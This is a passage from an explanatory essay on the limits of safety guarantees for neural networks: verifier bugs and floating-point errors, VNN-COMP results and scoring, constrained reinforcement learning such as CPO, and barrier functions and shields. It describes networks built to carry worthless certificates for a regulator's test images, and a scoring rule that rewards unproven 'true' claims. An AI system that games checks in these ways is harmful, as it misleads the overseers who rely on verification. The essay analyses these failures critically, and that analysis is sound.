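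Voráček and Hein designed these classifiers to fail. On ordinary classifiers, they found that the usual certificates were very similar to corrected ones. Jin and others reported in 2022 that floating-point attacks on certified networks indicate that some certificates are false, but the clearest failures are still in networks built or altered to produce them. The problem therefore matters most to regulators. Voráček and Hein describe a company that knows which test images an agency will use and submits a network with excellent but worthless certificates for those images. They compare this to the carmakers whose vehicles detected emissions tests.

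### Bugs that other tools did not catch

Rounding takes some subtlety to exploit, but ordinary programming errors can also make a verifier approve a false property. In the 2023 VNN-COMP, a yearly contest between verifiers, one benchmark consisted of image networks called vision transformers. The verifier Marabou reported proving every property in the benchmark, and no competitor could find a counterexample. The organisers later found that Marabou's results were unsound because of problems in how it used an external solver.

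In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) point out that the contest checked tools mainly against each other. If one tool reports a proof on a hard problem and nobody finds a counterexample, nobody knows whether the proof is right. They therefore built problems with known answers by training small networks to give the wrong label at one chosen point within the radius and the right label at all other points an attack was likely to test. They kept only the points that strong attacks failed to find, which left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. They also mixed in problems without a planted counterexample, so that a tool's makers could not assume that every property was false.

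The researchers tested four verifiers and used two versions of one of them, Marabou. The 2023 version of Marabou, NeuralSAT, and α,β-CROWN, which has won the contest in recent years, all reported proofs of properties that have known counterexamples. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no such mistakes, but neither could handle the vision transformers. On one network with nine hidden counterexamples, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, each in one of its two modes, reported that all nine properties were proved.

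The two tools had the same bug because they use the same library to compute bounds. The bug was in the handling of average pooling, which slides a small window across an image and replaces the values inside with their average. The library treated each step of the window as equal to the window's width, so that neighbouring windows never overlapped. When a network used another step size, the library computed bounds for a different network without warning. Its developers fixed the error once they had the test cases. Some of SoundnessBench's developers also work on α,β-CROWN, and they deserve credit for publishing a fault in their own tool. The cause of Marabou's errors remains unknown, though its developers suspect its interaction with a commercial solver.

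Agreement between two tools is weak evidence if both rely on the same code. SoundnessBench avoids this weakness, but its inputs contain at most 75 numbers, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. A tool that passes may also still have bugs in operations that the benchmark does not include.

### Errors in the 2026 competition

The 2026 contest gave 13 tools up to 3,373 problems in its main track. Ladner and colleagues count incorrect results and missing counterexamples together:

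| Tool (overall place) | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN (1) | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| vibecheck (2) | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT (3) | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT (4) | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| CORA (6) | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| SuperSimple (9) | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| ACT (10) | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| nnenum (11) | 683 | 695 | 58 |
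| SobolBox (12) | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| Agate (13) | 254 | 0 | 955 |

The other three tools had no recorded errors. The last column should not be read as a count of false proofs. Agate is an early version by one developer, who reports that a late bug garbled its counterexamples. This fits the results on a benchmark of sentence classifiers, where Agate received 661 penalties and other tools found valid counterexamples to 662 of the properties. Agate had probably found real violations but output them incorrectly. That error is much less dangerous than a false proof, which could persuade someone to deploy an unsafe network.

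NeuralSAT received 86 of its 94 penalties, and nnenum 54 of its 58, on the same sentence benchmark. This suggests that each tool had one recurring fault. NeuralSAT's other eight penalties and the winner's only one came on a version of SoundnessBench, which the α,β-CROWN team had itself submitted.

The "properties proved" column also includes answers that are not proofs. SobolBox samples inputs, searches for the most extreme outputs, and reports a property as true if none of these outputs breaks it. Its developer calls such answers "high-confidence but unsound". The contest still accepted 204 of them as proofs because no other tool had refuted them.

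The scoring rules can reward a tool for claiming proofs it does not have. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, but the organisers usually do not know the right answer and penalise a claimed proof only when someone produces a valid counterexample. A tool that guessed "true" would therefore gain points on average if its chance of being caught was below one in 16. The chance could easily be that low on hard problems, where counterexamples are difficult to find.

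The vision transformer benchmark had another perfect score in 2026, when ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties. The next best tool, α,β-CROWN, reported 123, and no tool found a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues do not say whether ACT is right. ACT may have a better method for these networks, but Marabou's perfect score in 2023 looked just as good at first, and ACT made ten errors on other benchmarks. Until someone checks the other 77 proofs, it is more accurate to say that ACT reported 200 proofs than that it verified 200 properties.

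The organisers also changed how they check counterexamples. Earlier contests accepted inputs slightly outside the permitted region, to allow for rounding, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample that the original problem did not allow. The 2026 rule requires the input to be exactly within the region. The organisers then run the network on that input with a fixed version of standard software. If the output clearly breaks the property, the counterexample counts and any tool that claimed a proof loses points. If the output falls short of breaking the property by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets full credit, but no other tool loses points.

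Under this rule, a proof and a counterexample for the same property can still both receive full points when the output is very close to the limit. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their reference run is a floating-point calculation, so it can differ from the exact network that many verifiers analyse. Borderline verdicts are repeatable under the rule, but they still depend on the software.

The second-place tool, vibecheck, was written largely by AI. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created it over two months with the coding assistant Claude Code, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It scored 2,278.6 points to the winner's 2,344.0 and had no recorded errors, even on SoundnessBench, where it found 39 counterexamples and proved 14 properties. The organisers could confirm its counterexamples by running the networks. The only support for its 1,947 proofs, as for those of most other tools, is that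 nobody refuted them.

### Proofs that someone else can check

A counterexample is easy to check because anyone can run the network on it. A proof-producing verifier is meant to make the answer "true" as easy to check, by producing a proof that a separate and much simpler program can check. For the small network whose input range the verifier split into three, the proof would list the three pieces and a lower bound on the margin for each. The checker would confirm that the pieces cover the whole range and that each bound is right, without needing to find the split. If a bug made the verifier skip the middle piece, the checker would reject the proof.

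Isac and others published a verifier that produces proofs in 2022, and several groups have since worked on similar tools. Zhou and colleagues note that the 2022 method is tied to one verifier and cannot test most of the rest. Ladner and colleagues call mandatory proofs a longer-term goal for the contest. Hard problems may have to be split into a huge number of pieces, so the proofs can be very long. The checker must also interpret the network file correctly. If it misread average pooling in the same way as the shared library, it would accept a valid proof about the wrong network.

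It takes less work to run the network on sample inputs and check whether the outputs stay within the verifier's bounds. This can expose a serious bug quickly, but finding no problem proves nothing. ACT includes such a check and still made ten errors.

Another option is to verify the certifier's code, as Tobler and others did. This removes programming errors from the certifier, but it still relies on the assumption that the network computes exactly, which is why Murray could find false certificates. The phrase "formally verified certifier" is accurate, but readers could easily take it to mean that the certificates hold for the running network.

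### Bounds that include rounding

Murray's remedy is to add an allowance for rounding to the check. The original certifier accepts an input if its margin Δ is larger than Kε, where K limits how fast the margin can change and ε is the radius. The new one requires roughly

> Δ > Kε + E,

where E is the most that rounding could shift the result anywhere within the radius. Suppose Δ is 0.50, K is 1.5 and ε is 0.3, so that Kε is 0.45. The original check passes. The new one passes if E is 0.02 and fails if E is 0.1. In an altered network E is very large, and Murray's method rejected every input whose certificate the earlier search had refuted.

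Allowing for rounding removes few certificates on most of the networks Murray tested. The exception is CIFAR-10, where measuring the network's behaviour in double precision before deployment recovers most of the lost certificates. In single precision, an older verifier that also allows for rounding lost most of its certificates on most of the networks because its allowance was too large.

Murray states precisely what the proof covers. A proof assistant has checked the theory, except for some standard facts about matrices that the proof assumes. A separate Python program issues the certificates, and no formal proof covers it. Murray's network is realistic, whereas Tobler and others had verified code but an idealised network. Murray used AI tools to develop both the proofs and the program. This matters little for the proofs, because the proof assistant checks each step and Murray personally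 audited the definitions, assumptions and main theorem statements, but the Python program has no comparable safeguard.

The theory also assumes the standard rules for rounding and covers only certain simple networks. It excludes networks that use smooth functions such as the sigmoid, because computing these functions introduces further rounding. An extension covers systems that replace extremely small numbers with zero to save time, but the proof assistant has not checked that extension.

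Szász and colleagues expect any practically sound verifier to need strong assumptions about where the network runs. An engineer can make such assumptions true by fixing the hardware, the precision and the order of addition, though this makes the network somewhat slower. Fixed-point arithmetic, which spaces its numbers evenly, is another option because it allows a firm limit on rounding error. For smoothing, Voráček and Hein offer a corrected procedure that adds almost no computing time for images and requires only a source of fair coin flips, so people who certify image classifiers this way have little reason to keep using the older procedure.

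Some developers have already narrowed their wording. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), PyRAT's team describes the tool as "maintaining floating-point soundness". The team's 2026 description adds "on CPU", meaning on an ordinary processor. The team chose a machine with a graphics processor for the 2026 contest, so readers cannot assume that this claim covers all of its results that year.

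Fetzer's objection applies even to a perfect proof about floating-point arithmetic, because chips wear out and break. VIPER's designers responded with a later version that runs in pairs and halts if their outputs differ. Using this method for neural networks needs care, because two working graphics processors that add in different orders can produce slightly different scores. Engineers must either force both to use the same order or decide how large a difference to ignore.

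## What "safe" means in safe reinforcement learning

Even on perfect hardware, a proof about a program guarantees only the property it proves. In reinforcement learning, that property is often much weaker than the word "safe" suggests.

At each step, a reinforcement-learning agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that its designers chose to reflect progress on the task. Its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, is usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. After a batch of attempts, called episodes, a learning algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Nothing in this procedure keeps the agent out of dangerous situations, and it may have to cause damage before it learns to avoid it.

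### An average over episodes

Researchers usually add safety by giving the agent a second signal, a cost, for things it should avoid. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a decision problem with both signals, in which the agent must

> maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ d.

The designer chooses the limit d. Limits on expected cost are the most common kind in the field, according to Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*. But an expected cost is an average, and it says little about any single episode. Suppose that d is 25. One policy costs 25 in every episode, and another costs nothing in 99% of episodes and 2,500 in the other 1%. Both average 25, so both count as safe. Other requirements separate them:

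| Requirement | 25 every time | 0 or 2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 25 | met | met |
| Cost above 25 in at most 0.5% of episodes | met | broken |
| Average cost of the worst 1% of episodes at most 100 | met | broken |
| No cost at all in at least 99% of episodes | broken | met |
| No cost at any step, ever | broken | broken |

Which policy is safer depends on what the cost measures. If it counts the seconds a vehicle spends outside its lane, the second policy's rare cost of 2,500 is the bigger worry. If any cost means somebody got hurt, the first policy hurts people in every episode and the second in one out of a hundred.

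A limit on the probability of failure suits events such as a crash that ends the episode. Designers can express it in a CMDP by assigning a cost of 1 to a crash, because the expected total cost then equals the probability of crashing. This is no longer true with discounting, which most of the theory uses to keep totals finite. Discounting multiplies a cost that arises t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 200 counts as only 0.13 of a crash, so a policy that crashes at that point in 7% of episodes meets a discounted limit of 1%.

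Limits that apply at every step are the strictest. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of torque on a robot's joints, where exceeding the limit once can ruin the hardware. Engineers often enforce such limits with a separate program, like the shield on the robot arm. A CMDP can also express them if d is set to zero, as in *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025). Costs are never negative, so they can average zero only if practically every episode has zero cost.

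### When the limit applies

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the release note for a set of simulated robot tasks, describes the goal as algorithms that are "safe even while learning". Many algorithms in the field have guarantees that apply only at the end of learning.

Lagrangian methods, also called primal-dual methods, are an example. They multiply the cost by a penalty weight and subtract the result from the reward. They raise the weight while the policy's cost is over the limit and lower it while the cost is under. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) explains that the weight lags behind the agent's behaviour. While the weight is still low, the agent can act unsafely. By the time it catches up, it may be so high that the agent becomes too cautious, so the cost swings back and forth around the limit. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) points out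 that such a method ensures safety once the policy has converged but guarantees nothing about the policies it tries before then.

Other theorems bound the average violation over all the policies that an algorithm tries, which lets overcautious policies cancel out dangerous ones. If the limit is 25 and the policies alternate between expected costs of 0 and 50, the average violation is zero, even though half of the policies have an expected cost of twice the limit. A bound on the average excess over the limit would not have this problem, because policies under the limit would count as zero. In this example, the average excess is 12.5.

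*A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2025) compares the guarantees of several algorithms and the amount of experience each needs. Four of its entries cover the range. The third column shows roughly how many times more experience an algorithm needs when the permitted error halves. A simulator here means a program that can report the reward and cost of any action in any state.

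| Guarantee | Algorithm | Growth in experience | Needs a simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average violation no larger than the permitted error | NPG-PD | 4 times | yes |
| Average violation of zero | C-NPG-PDA | 16 times | no |
| No violation by the last policy | RPG-PD | 16,384 times | yes |
| No violation by any policy during learning, with high probability | LB-SGD | 64 times | no |

The theorems cover different kinds of policy, so these figures don't show how much experience each guarantee requires. Two other algorithms in the comparison have only the weakest guarantee and still need 64 times as much experience.

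Ni and Kamgarpour prove the guarantee for LB-SGD. The algorithm takes the logarithm of the room left under the limit and adds a multiple of it to the reward. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the room shrinks to zero, which pushes the policy away from the limit. It is undefined for a policy at or over the limit, so learning has to start from a policy that is already under it.

They call the result safe exploration, meaning that every policy in the sequence has an expected cost within the limit. With a limit of d = 25, the policy with an episode cost of 0 or 2,500 would qualify at every stage of training. The words "with high probability" cover the risk that the algorithm misjudges a policy's average cost from a limited sample, not the risk of a disastrous episode.

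### The bound for constrained policy optimisation

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced CPO, the best-known attempt to keep an agent within its limit during training. Researchers still use it as a baseline. At each update, CPO searches only policies close to the current one. Among those with an estimated cost of at most d, it chooses the one with the highest estimated reward.

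The estimates come from situations that the current policy got into. A new policy will get into somewhat different ones, so its true cost can be higher than estimated. Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on how much higher:

> expected cost of the new policy ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1 − γ)²

In this formula, δ is a step size, not a probability of failure. It limits how far one update can change the policy's action probabilities, on average over the states visited. The symbol ε measures a change in expected future cost, not a perturbation radius. It is the largest change, up or down, that can result in any state if the agent chooses one action by the new policy and then goes back to the old one.

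With the common settings δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the slack is (√0.02 × 0.99 / 0.01²)ε, or about 1,400ε. It is this large mainly because the formula divides by 1 − γ twice, and each division multiplies the result by 100. One factor of 100 comes from adding up costs over a long future, and the other from the new policy drifting into states that the old one rarely visited.

If an agent can incur a cost of at most 1 per step, its discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100. Once ε is above about 0.07, the slack alone is more than 100, so the theorem rules out nothing. ε gets that large if the new policy's choice of action changes the expected future cost by more than about 0.07 in even one state.

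The bound describes the worst case, so CPO's real violations may be small. The bound is also much tighter over short horizons, with a slack of only 13ε at γ = 0.9. Smaller steps also reduce the slack, but making it 100 times smaller requires a δ 10,000 times smaller.

Achiam and colleagues also derived an update with a stronger guarantee, that it never breaks the limit if the first policy complies. Its steps might be too small in practice, so they proposed CPO as an approximation instead.

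The paper does not always distinguish between the two updates. Its abstract describes CPO's guarantee as "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration", but its section on related work drops "near" and describes a method that "guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training", which is true only of the update with the small steps. It is unusual for the abstract to be the more careful part. Later papers have copied both versions. *Fault Identification Enhancement with Reinforcement Learning (FIERL)* (2024) keeps the "near", while Wachi and Sui (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, credit CPO with "guaranteeing safety in terms of constraint satisfaction".

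### From the theorem to the program

Even the weaker guarantee applies to an update that no computer can carry out exactly for a large network. The program differs from the theorem in several ways:

| In the theorem | In the program |
|---|---|
| Exact expected costs and rewards | Estimates from a batch of sampled episodes |
| The true effect of a change to the network on reward and cost | A straight-line approximation |
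| The true distance between the two policies | A quadratic approximation |
| An exact solution | An approximate one, because inverting the matrix involved would take too long |
| Some nearby policy has an estimated cost within the limit | A recovery step if there is none |

The last row matters most when a bad update has taken the policy so far over the limit that no nearby policy complies. The theorem then no longer applies, and the program stops optimizing reward and reduces cost as fast as it can until a nearby policy complies.

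Achiam and colleagues state these approximations and add two safeguards. The program shortens a proposed step until the sampled estimates satisfy the limit. It can also add to the true cost a learned estimate of the chance of entering an unsafe state soon. Keeping this larger cost under d leaves a margin for error.

The safeguards worked well in the paper's experiments, in which simulated robots ran in circles inside a safe zone or collected apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit throughout training, and nearly did so even when the cost wasn't inflated. The Lagrangian method in the comparison often exceeded the limit. These results support the claim that CPO approximately enforces its limit on such tasks, but not the bound, which is so loose that almost no experiment could contradict it.

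### Results on Safety Gym

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) introduces Safety Gym and tests CPO on 18 of its tasks. Achiam had also led the work on CPO. In each task, a simulated robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding unsafe interactions, such as touching fragile vases or entering marked danger areas. Episodes last 1,000 steps. Each step with an unsafe interaction adds 1 to the episode's total, and the limit on the average total is 25.

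A robot can therefore spend 2.5% of its time doing something unsafe and still comply. It can also drive into a danger area in one episode out of 40 and stay there for all 1,000 steps, as long as it does nothing unsafe in the other 39. The benchmark adds all hazards together, so one step inside a danger area counts the same as one collision with a moving object.

Ray and colleagues compared five algorithms at the end of training. PPO and TRPO are standard algorithms that ignore cost. The table gives average reward and average excess cost over the limit, both relative to PPO.

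| Algorithm | Reward | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 |

CPO's excess over the limit was more than half that of an algorithm that ignored safety. On the tasks with a four-legged robot, CPO's excess was slightly larger than PPO's. The Lagrangian methods, which have no guarantee during training, came close to the limit but gave up most of the reward to do so. On the four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian earned essentially no reward.

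Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failure to approximation errors and say that their result contradicts the one from 2017. This calls for some caution because they left out the inflated cost that had served as CPO's safety margin, tuned every algorithm by hand and trained each one only three times per task. But the bound doesn't rely on that margin, so the comparison is still a fair test of how much a user can learn from the bound.

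They also recommend judging safety during training by the average cost per step over the whole run. They acknowledge that highs and lows can cancel out, so a run with wild swings can have the same average as a steady one.

More recent tests use Safety Gymnasium, a similar suite. *SteinGate* (2026) reports that on four of the suite's tasks, CPO's cost stayed close to or above the limit, with frequent violations during training. The Lagrangian methods also stayed above the limit, unlike in Safety Gym. In *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a variant of CPO called PCPO earned high rewards but did not find a compliant policy at the same limit of 25. The paper's new method kept to the limit better than its rivals, but still exceeded it frequently with the settings chosen for these tasks.

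Each paper introduces a new algorithm and compares it with older ones, which gives the researchers more reason to tune the new one. The results are therefore weak evidence about which algorithm is best. They are better evidence that CPO does not reliably stay within its limit, because Ray and colleagues, who had no rival algorithm to promote, found the same.

Some new papers measure safety in ways that don't let good episodes cancel out bad ones. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) reports the share of episodes that violate the constraint, which its method kept below 0.5% on two of four tasks. Belouadah and colleagues measure how often violations occur during training and how quickly the agent recovers from them.

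### Safety at every step while learning

A few methods do guarantee safety at every step from the start of learning. SNO-MDP, by Wachi and Sui, is a good example because its assumptions are easy to see. In their test case, a Mars rover must never enter terrain steeper than 25 degrees but does not know in advance where that terrain is. The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − Δ, the rover never enters an unsafe place. This probability applies to the whole run, not to each step separately.

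The rover measures the terrain around it, and a statistical model called a Gaussian process turns the measurements into a range of likely values for each place. Suppose the model shows with high confidence that the slope at one spot is at most 15 degrees. If the slope cannot change by more than 2 degrees per metre, everywhere within 5 metres of that spot is at most 25 degrees and therefore safe. The rover goes only to places that pass this test, and only if it can get back. It expands the safe area until further exploration would add little, and then collects as much reward as it can inside that area.

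The theorem rests on these main assumptions:

| Assumption | What it means for the rover |
|---|---|
| A starting area already known to be safe | Somebody has checked the landing site |
| A finite number of places, with movements known exactly | A command to go north always moves it one square north, and the wheels never slip |
| A known limit on how fast safety changes with distance | No ledge hides between two gentle squares |
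| A known bound on the norm of the safety function | Somebody can put a number on how irregular the terrain is overall |

The norm in the last row measures how sharply a function varies, relative to the statistical model in use. Engineers rarely have a way to know it. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) studies SafeOpt, an earlier family of methods from which SNO-MDP takes the assumption that this norm stays below a given bound. If the assumed bound is too low, the method can easily take unsafe actions. If it is much too high, the method can get stuck because it can no longer confirm that anything new is safe.

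In practice, people often replace the bound with a rule of thumb. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) points out that this gives up the whole theoretical guarantee, and concludes that nobody can currently ensure that methods relying on such a bound are safe in practice. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead estimates the norm from data and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe. Such a proof needs other assumptions, because a finite set of measurements can't rule out a sharp spike between measured points.

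Wachi and Sui also departed in their experiments from their theorem, which sets the width of the model's ranges by a formula that includes the norm bound and Δ. The experiments instead use a fixed setting of 2, which by the paper's definitions means about 1.4 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. A normally distributed quantity falls below such a range about 8% of the time, so the guarantee does not cover the runs the paper reports.

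No run of the new method took an unsafe action, but neither did any run of the two older methods in the comparison, which are also designed to stay safe. Without a less cautious method in the comparison, readers can't tell how dangerous the terrain was.

Caution reduces reward. On a map of 1,200 squares made from real Martian terrain data, SNO-MDP collected 49% of the reward that a rover with complete knowledge would have collected. Adding a rule that ends the exploration of safety earlier raised this to 78%, and the theorem still holds with that rule.

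A bigger drawback of SNO-MDP is that it applies to far fewer problems. It assumes that the agent moves between a finite number of squares and that we know exactly where each step will take it, and neither is true of a four-legged robot. CPO can run on such a robot because it assumes much less. But Ray and colleagues note that standard methods that learn without a model of the environment or a store of past experience have to keep running into hazards to learn about them. SNO-MDP avoids this because its assumptions let it infer things about places it has not visited.

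### Where an average is enough

Researchers who use expected-cost limits can fairly reply to much of this criticism that an average is the right thing to limit for some problems. For example, a company with 10,000 delivery robots cares about its total repair bill, which depends on the average cost per trip and hardly at all on any single trip. Wagner and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of expected-cost limits, accept them for wear and tear and for the use of resources such as battery power. Kushwaha and colleagues add that these limits cover many practical cases and have the best-developed theory.

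Wagner and colleagues object to using a positive limit when the cost stands for a catastrophe, since even one catastrophe is unacceptable. They single out the customary limit of 25. Setting the limit to zero is more honest but makes learning harder. They report that CPO then often reaches a low cost but performs its task poorly.

They give the example of a robot that earns its reward by entering a room and then choosing between two actions, one of them dangerous. While the robot's policy exceeds the cost limit, CPO only changes the policy to reduce cost as fast as possible, which means keeping the robot out of the room. The robot never becomes more likely to enter, even though the room would be harmless if it learned to choose the safe action.

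Their own algorithm requires only part of the possible reduction in cost at each update, which leaves the robot free to learn the safe action. They prove that an idealised version converges to zero cost in problems with finitely many states, if some policy achieves zero cost. For the version they run, they prove only that sufficiently small steps reduce cost. In the abstract, they separate the two results correctly. Neither result concerns safety during training, which they assume takes place in a simulator or under controlled conditions.

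Ray and colleagues defend constraints more generally. With a single reward, the designer has to guess how large a penalty will make the agent safe, and a wrong guess produces either a dangerous agent or a useless one. With a limit, the designer can state the requirement directly. They also point out that the CMDP framework allows limits on the probability of high costs, on the worst episodes or on each state separately. The framework therefore doesn't require the averages that researchers commonly rely on.

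They also respond to the complaint that any such limit depends on a cost function that may be wrong. They think an agent could learn costs from human judgements, just as it can learn rewards. They expect a learned rule such as "do not physically strike a human" to transfer between tasks better than a learned reward would. They present this as a conjecture, and their benchmark does not test it, because its designers wrote every cost function by hand.

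## Guarantees that hold only inside a model of the world

The Mars rover's guarantee assumed that a command to go north always moves the rover one square north. Any proof about a machine that acts on its surroundings needs assumptions about what each action does. A world model is the mathematical description that contains those assumptions. The proof is about the machine as the world model describes it, so it applies to the real machine only as far as that description is accurate.

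Control engineers, who design the systems that steer cars, aircraft and robots, have long worked within this limit. Some AI researchers now want to apply the same kind of proof to advanced AI systems, which would require world models that describe far more than a vehicle and a road.

### Barrier functions

A controller reads a system's state, such as its position and speed, and chooses an action. A barrier function turns the state into a single number, B, which engineers use to prove that the system never enters an unsafe state. Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, use three conditions:

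1. B is zero or less in every state where the system may start.
2. B is above zero in every unsafe state.
3. Wherever B is exactly zero, it is falling.

For the system to reach an unsafe state, B would have to rise from zero or less to above zero. B changes smoothly, so it would have to pass through zero on the way up, and condition 3 rules that out. The argument covers all future time and doesn't require simulating the system or solving its equations of motion. But whether B is falling depends on how the state changes, and the description of that change comes from the world model.

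A common variant limits how fast B may rise in every state, not just at zero. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, a survey of the field, give a condition whose simplest form is

> rate of change of B ≤ −kB, for some positive constant k.

B may rise quickly deep inside the safe set, where it is far below zero. It may hardly rise near the edge, and it must fall outside the set, so a system that starts outside moves back towards the safe set.

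### A car on a wet road

Suppose a car is travelling at speed v towards a wall d metres away. An engineer assumes that full braking always slows it by more than 7 metres per second each second (7 m/s²), and chooses

> B = v²/14 − d.

The first term is the distance the car would need to stop if it braked at 7 m/s². The controller does not intervene while B is below zero and applies full braking when B reaches zero.

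Condition 1 holds if the car starts far enough away. Condition 2 holds because d is negative once the car has passed the wall's surface. For condition 3, let a be the actual deceleration. The first term falls at a rate of av/7 while the distance shrinks at rate v, so B changes at rate v(1 − a/7). This is negative for a moving car whenever a is above 7, and a car that has stopped stays where it is. The controller is therefore provably safe under the engineer's assumption.

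At 20 m/s (72 km/h), the controller starts braking 28.6 metres from the wall. What happens next depends on the road:

| Road | Actual deceleration | Stopping distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 8 m/s² | 25 m | The car stops 3.6 m before the wall |
| Wet | 5 m/s² | 40 m | The car hits the wall at 10.7 m/s (38 km/h) |

The proof is correct, but the theorem does not apply on the wet road. There, B rises at a rate of 2v/7 during full braking, which violates condition 3.

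The engineer could assume 5 m/s² instead, and the car would start braking 40 metres away. But on ice that allows only 1 m/s², it would need 200 metres. A figure low enough for every road would make the car almost useless, so somebody has to choose a limit. The accurate claim is "stops in time on any road that allows more than 7 m/s²".

The guarantee also needs a limit on sensor error. If the distance sensor reads 5 metres too high, the car starts braking 23.6 metres from the wall and hits it even on the dry road. Dawson and colleagues describe a stricter barrier condition that allows for a known maximum measurement error, but in 2022 they knew of no published work that had automatically produced a barrier function that meets it.

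### Shields

A shield blocks actions that a model predicts will lead to harm. The robot arm's safety program is a shield, and the braking controller is a simpler one that checks the driver's actions. The proof does not need to cover the controller behind the shield, which can be a neural network that nobody understands.

In *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024) describe a shield that works much like the arm's. It lets an action through if its model predicts that the next state will be inside a region already verified as safe. Otherwise it substitutes the action of a backup policy, which provably keeps the system inside the region. They write that this "can ensure strict long-term constraint satisfaction for an arbitrary policy".

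The claim does hold for an "arbitrary policy", but only under one model of how the system moves. The shield uses that model to predict the next state, and the proof for the backup policy uses it too. On the wet road, the shield lets the driver carry on to 28.6 metres because its model predicts that there is still time to brake.

Other shields choose the permitted action closest to the one the controller proposed. Dawson and colleagues warn that a system with a goal can then get stuck when no safe direction leads closer to the goal. A robot stopped in front of an obstacle satisfies its safety specification even if it never moves again.

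They also suggest pairing an unverified barrier function with a monitor that checks the barrier condition while the system runs and switches to a fail-safe mode if the condition fails. This is sensible, but it helps only if a safe option still remains at that point. In the wet-road example, the monitor would detect B rising as soon as the brakes came on, with 28.6 metres left and 40 needed to stop. A sensor that measured the road's grip earlier would be more useful.

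### Learning the function from samples

An engineer can find B by hand for a braking car. For a walking robot or a drone in turbulent air, usually nobody knows a suitable formula, so researchers train a neural network to serve as B.

During training, a program samples states, measures how far the network violates each condition at those states, and adjusts the network to reduce the average violation. In one example from Dawson and colleagues, a satellite has to stay within a certain range of distances from another. Its state consists of six numbers, three for position and three for velocity, and they trained the network on 100,000 sampled states. These samples are sparse, since even a regular grid of 100,000 points would have fewer than seven values along each of the six dimensions.

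The proof requires the conditions to hold in every state, including those between the samples. Dawson and colleagues state that zero training error is only statistical evidence that the function is valid, not a guarantee. They describe three ways to get from the samples to a guarantee.

The method that takes the least computation is to test many states and infer that the conditions probably hold in nearly all the others. A second method uses a limit on how fast a condition can change between neighbouring states. Suppose the state is a single number, the value of the condition can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, and the tested points are 0.1 apart. Every state is then within 0.05 of a tested point, so a margin of 0.1 at every tested point proves the condition everywhere. With 100 points along each dimension, the second method needs 10,000 tests for two dimensions and a trillion for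 six.

The third way is to give the conditions to a solver that either proves them for all states or returns a counterexample. Researchers add the counterexample to the training data, train again and repeat. The computation required typically grows exponentially with the size of the network. In 2022, Dawson and colleagues reported demonstrations on networks with 16 and 30 neurons, and knew of no effective solution for networks with more than 100.

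The paper's own wording blurs the distinction between these methods. The introduction lists "provably safe" control of more than 1,000 agents among the successes of learned certificates. The section on verification cites the same work as an example of the first method, inference from samples, and calls the guarantees of such methods "relatively soft". A probabilistic bound can be a real theorem, but someone who reads only the introduction will assume that the proof covers every state.

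Unverified functions have also been used on real robots. He et al. (2024) used one as a safety filter for a robot dog that had to avoid obstacles. Yang et al. later found a path that started in a state the function rated as safe and ended in a violation, which a valid function would rule out.

### Papers that verify the learned function

Zhao and colleagues train two networks together, a controller and a barrier function, and then use a solver to check the three conditions for all states. In their running example, a car moving at constant speed must follow a straight line. They train on a grid of 256 by 256 states, and the networks have only 5 and 10 hidden neurons. The guarantee is deterministic and has no time limit, but it applies only to a car that obeys two simple equations exactly.

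Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti (2022), in *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions*, deal with systems subject to random disturbances. Their function is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. If it starts no higher than γ and rises by at most β per step on average, then

> probability of staying safe for H steps ≥ 1 − (γ + βH).

Suppose γ is 0.03 and β is 0.001. After 100 steps, the average of B is at most 0.13, if each run is held in place once it becomes unsafe. B is at least 1 for every unsafe run and never negative, so at most 13% of runs can be unsafe. After 970 steps, the lower bound on the probability of staying safe has fallen to zero.

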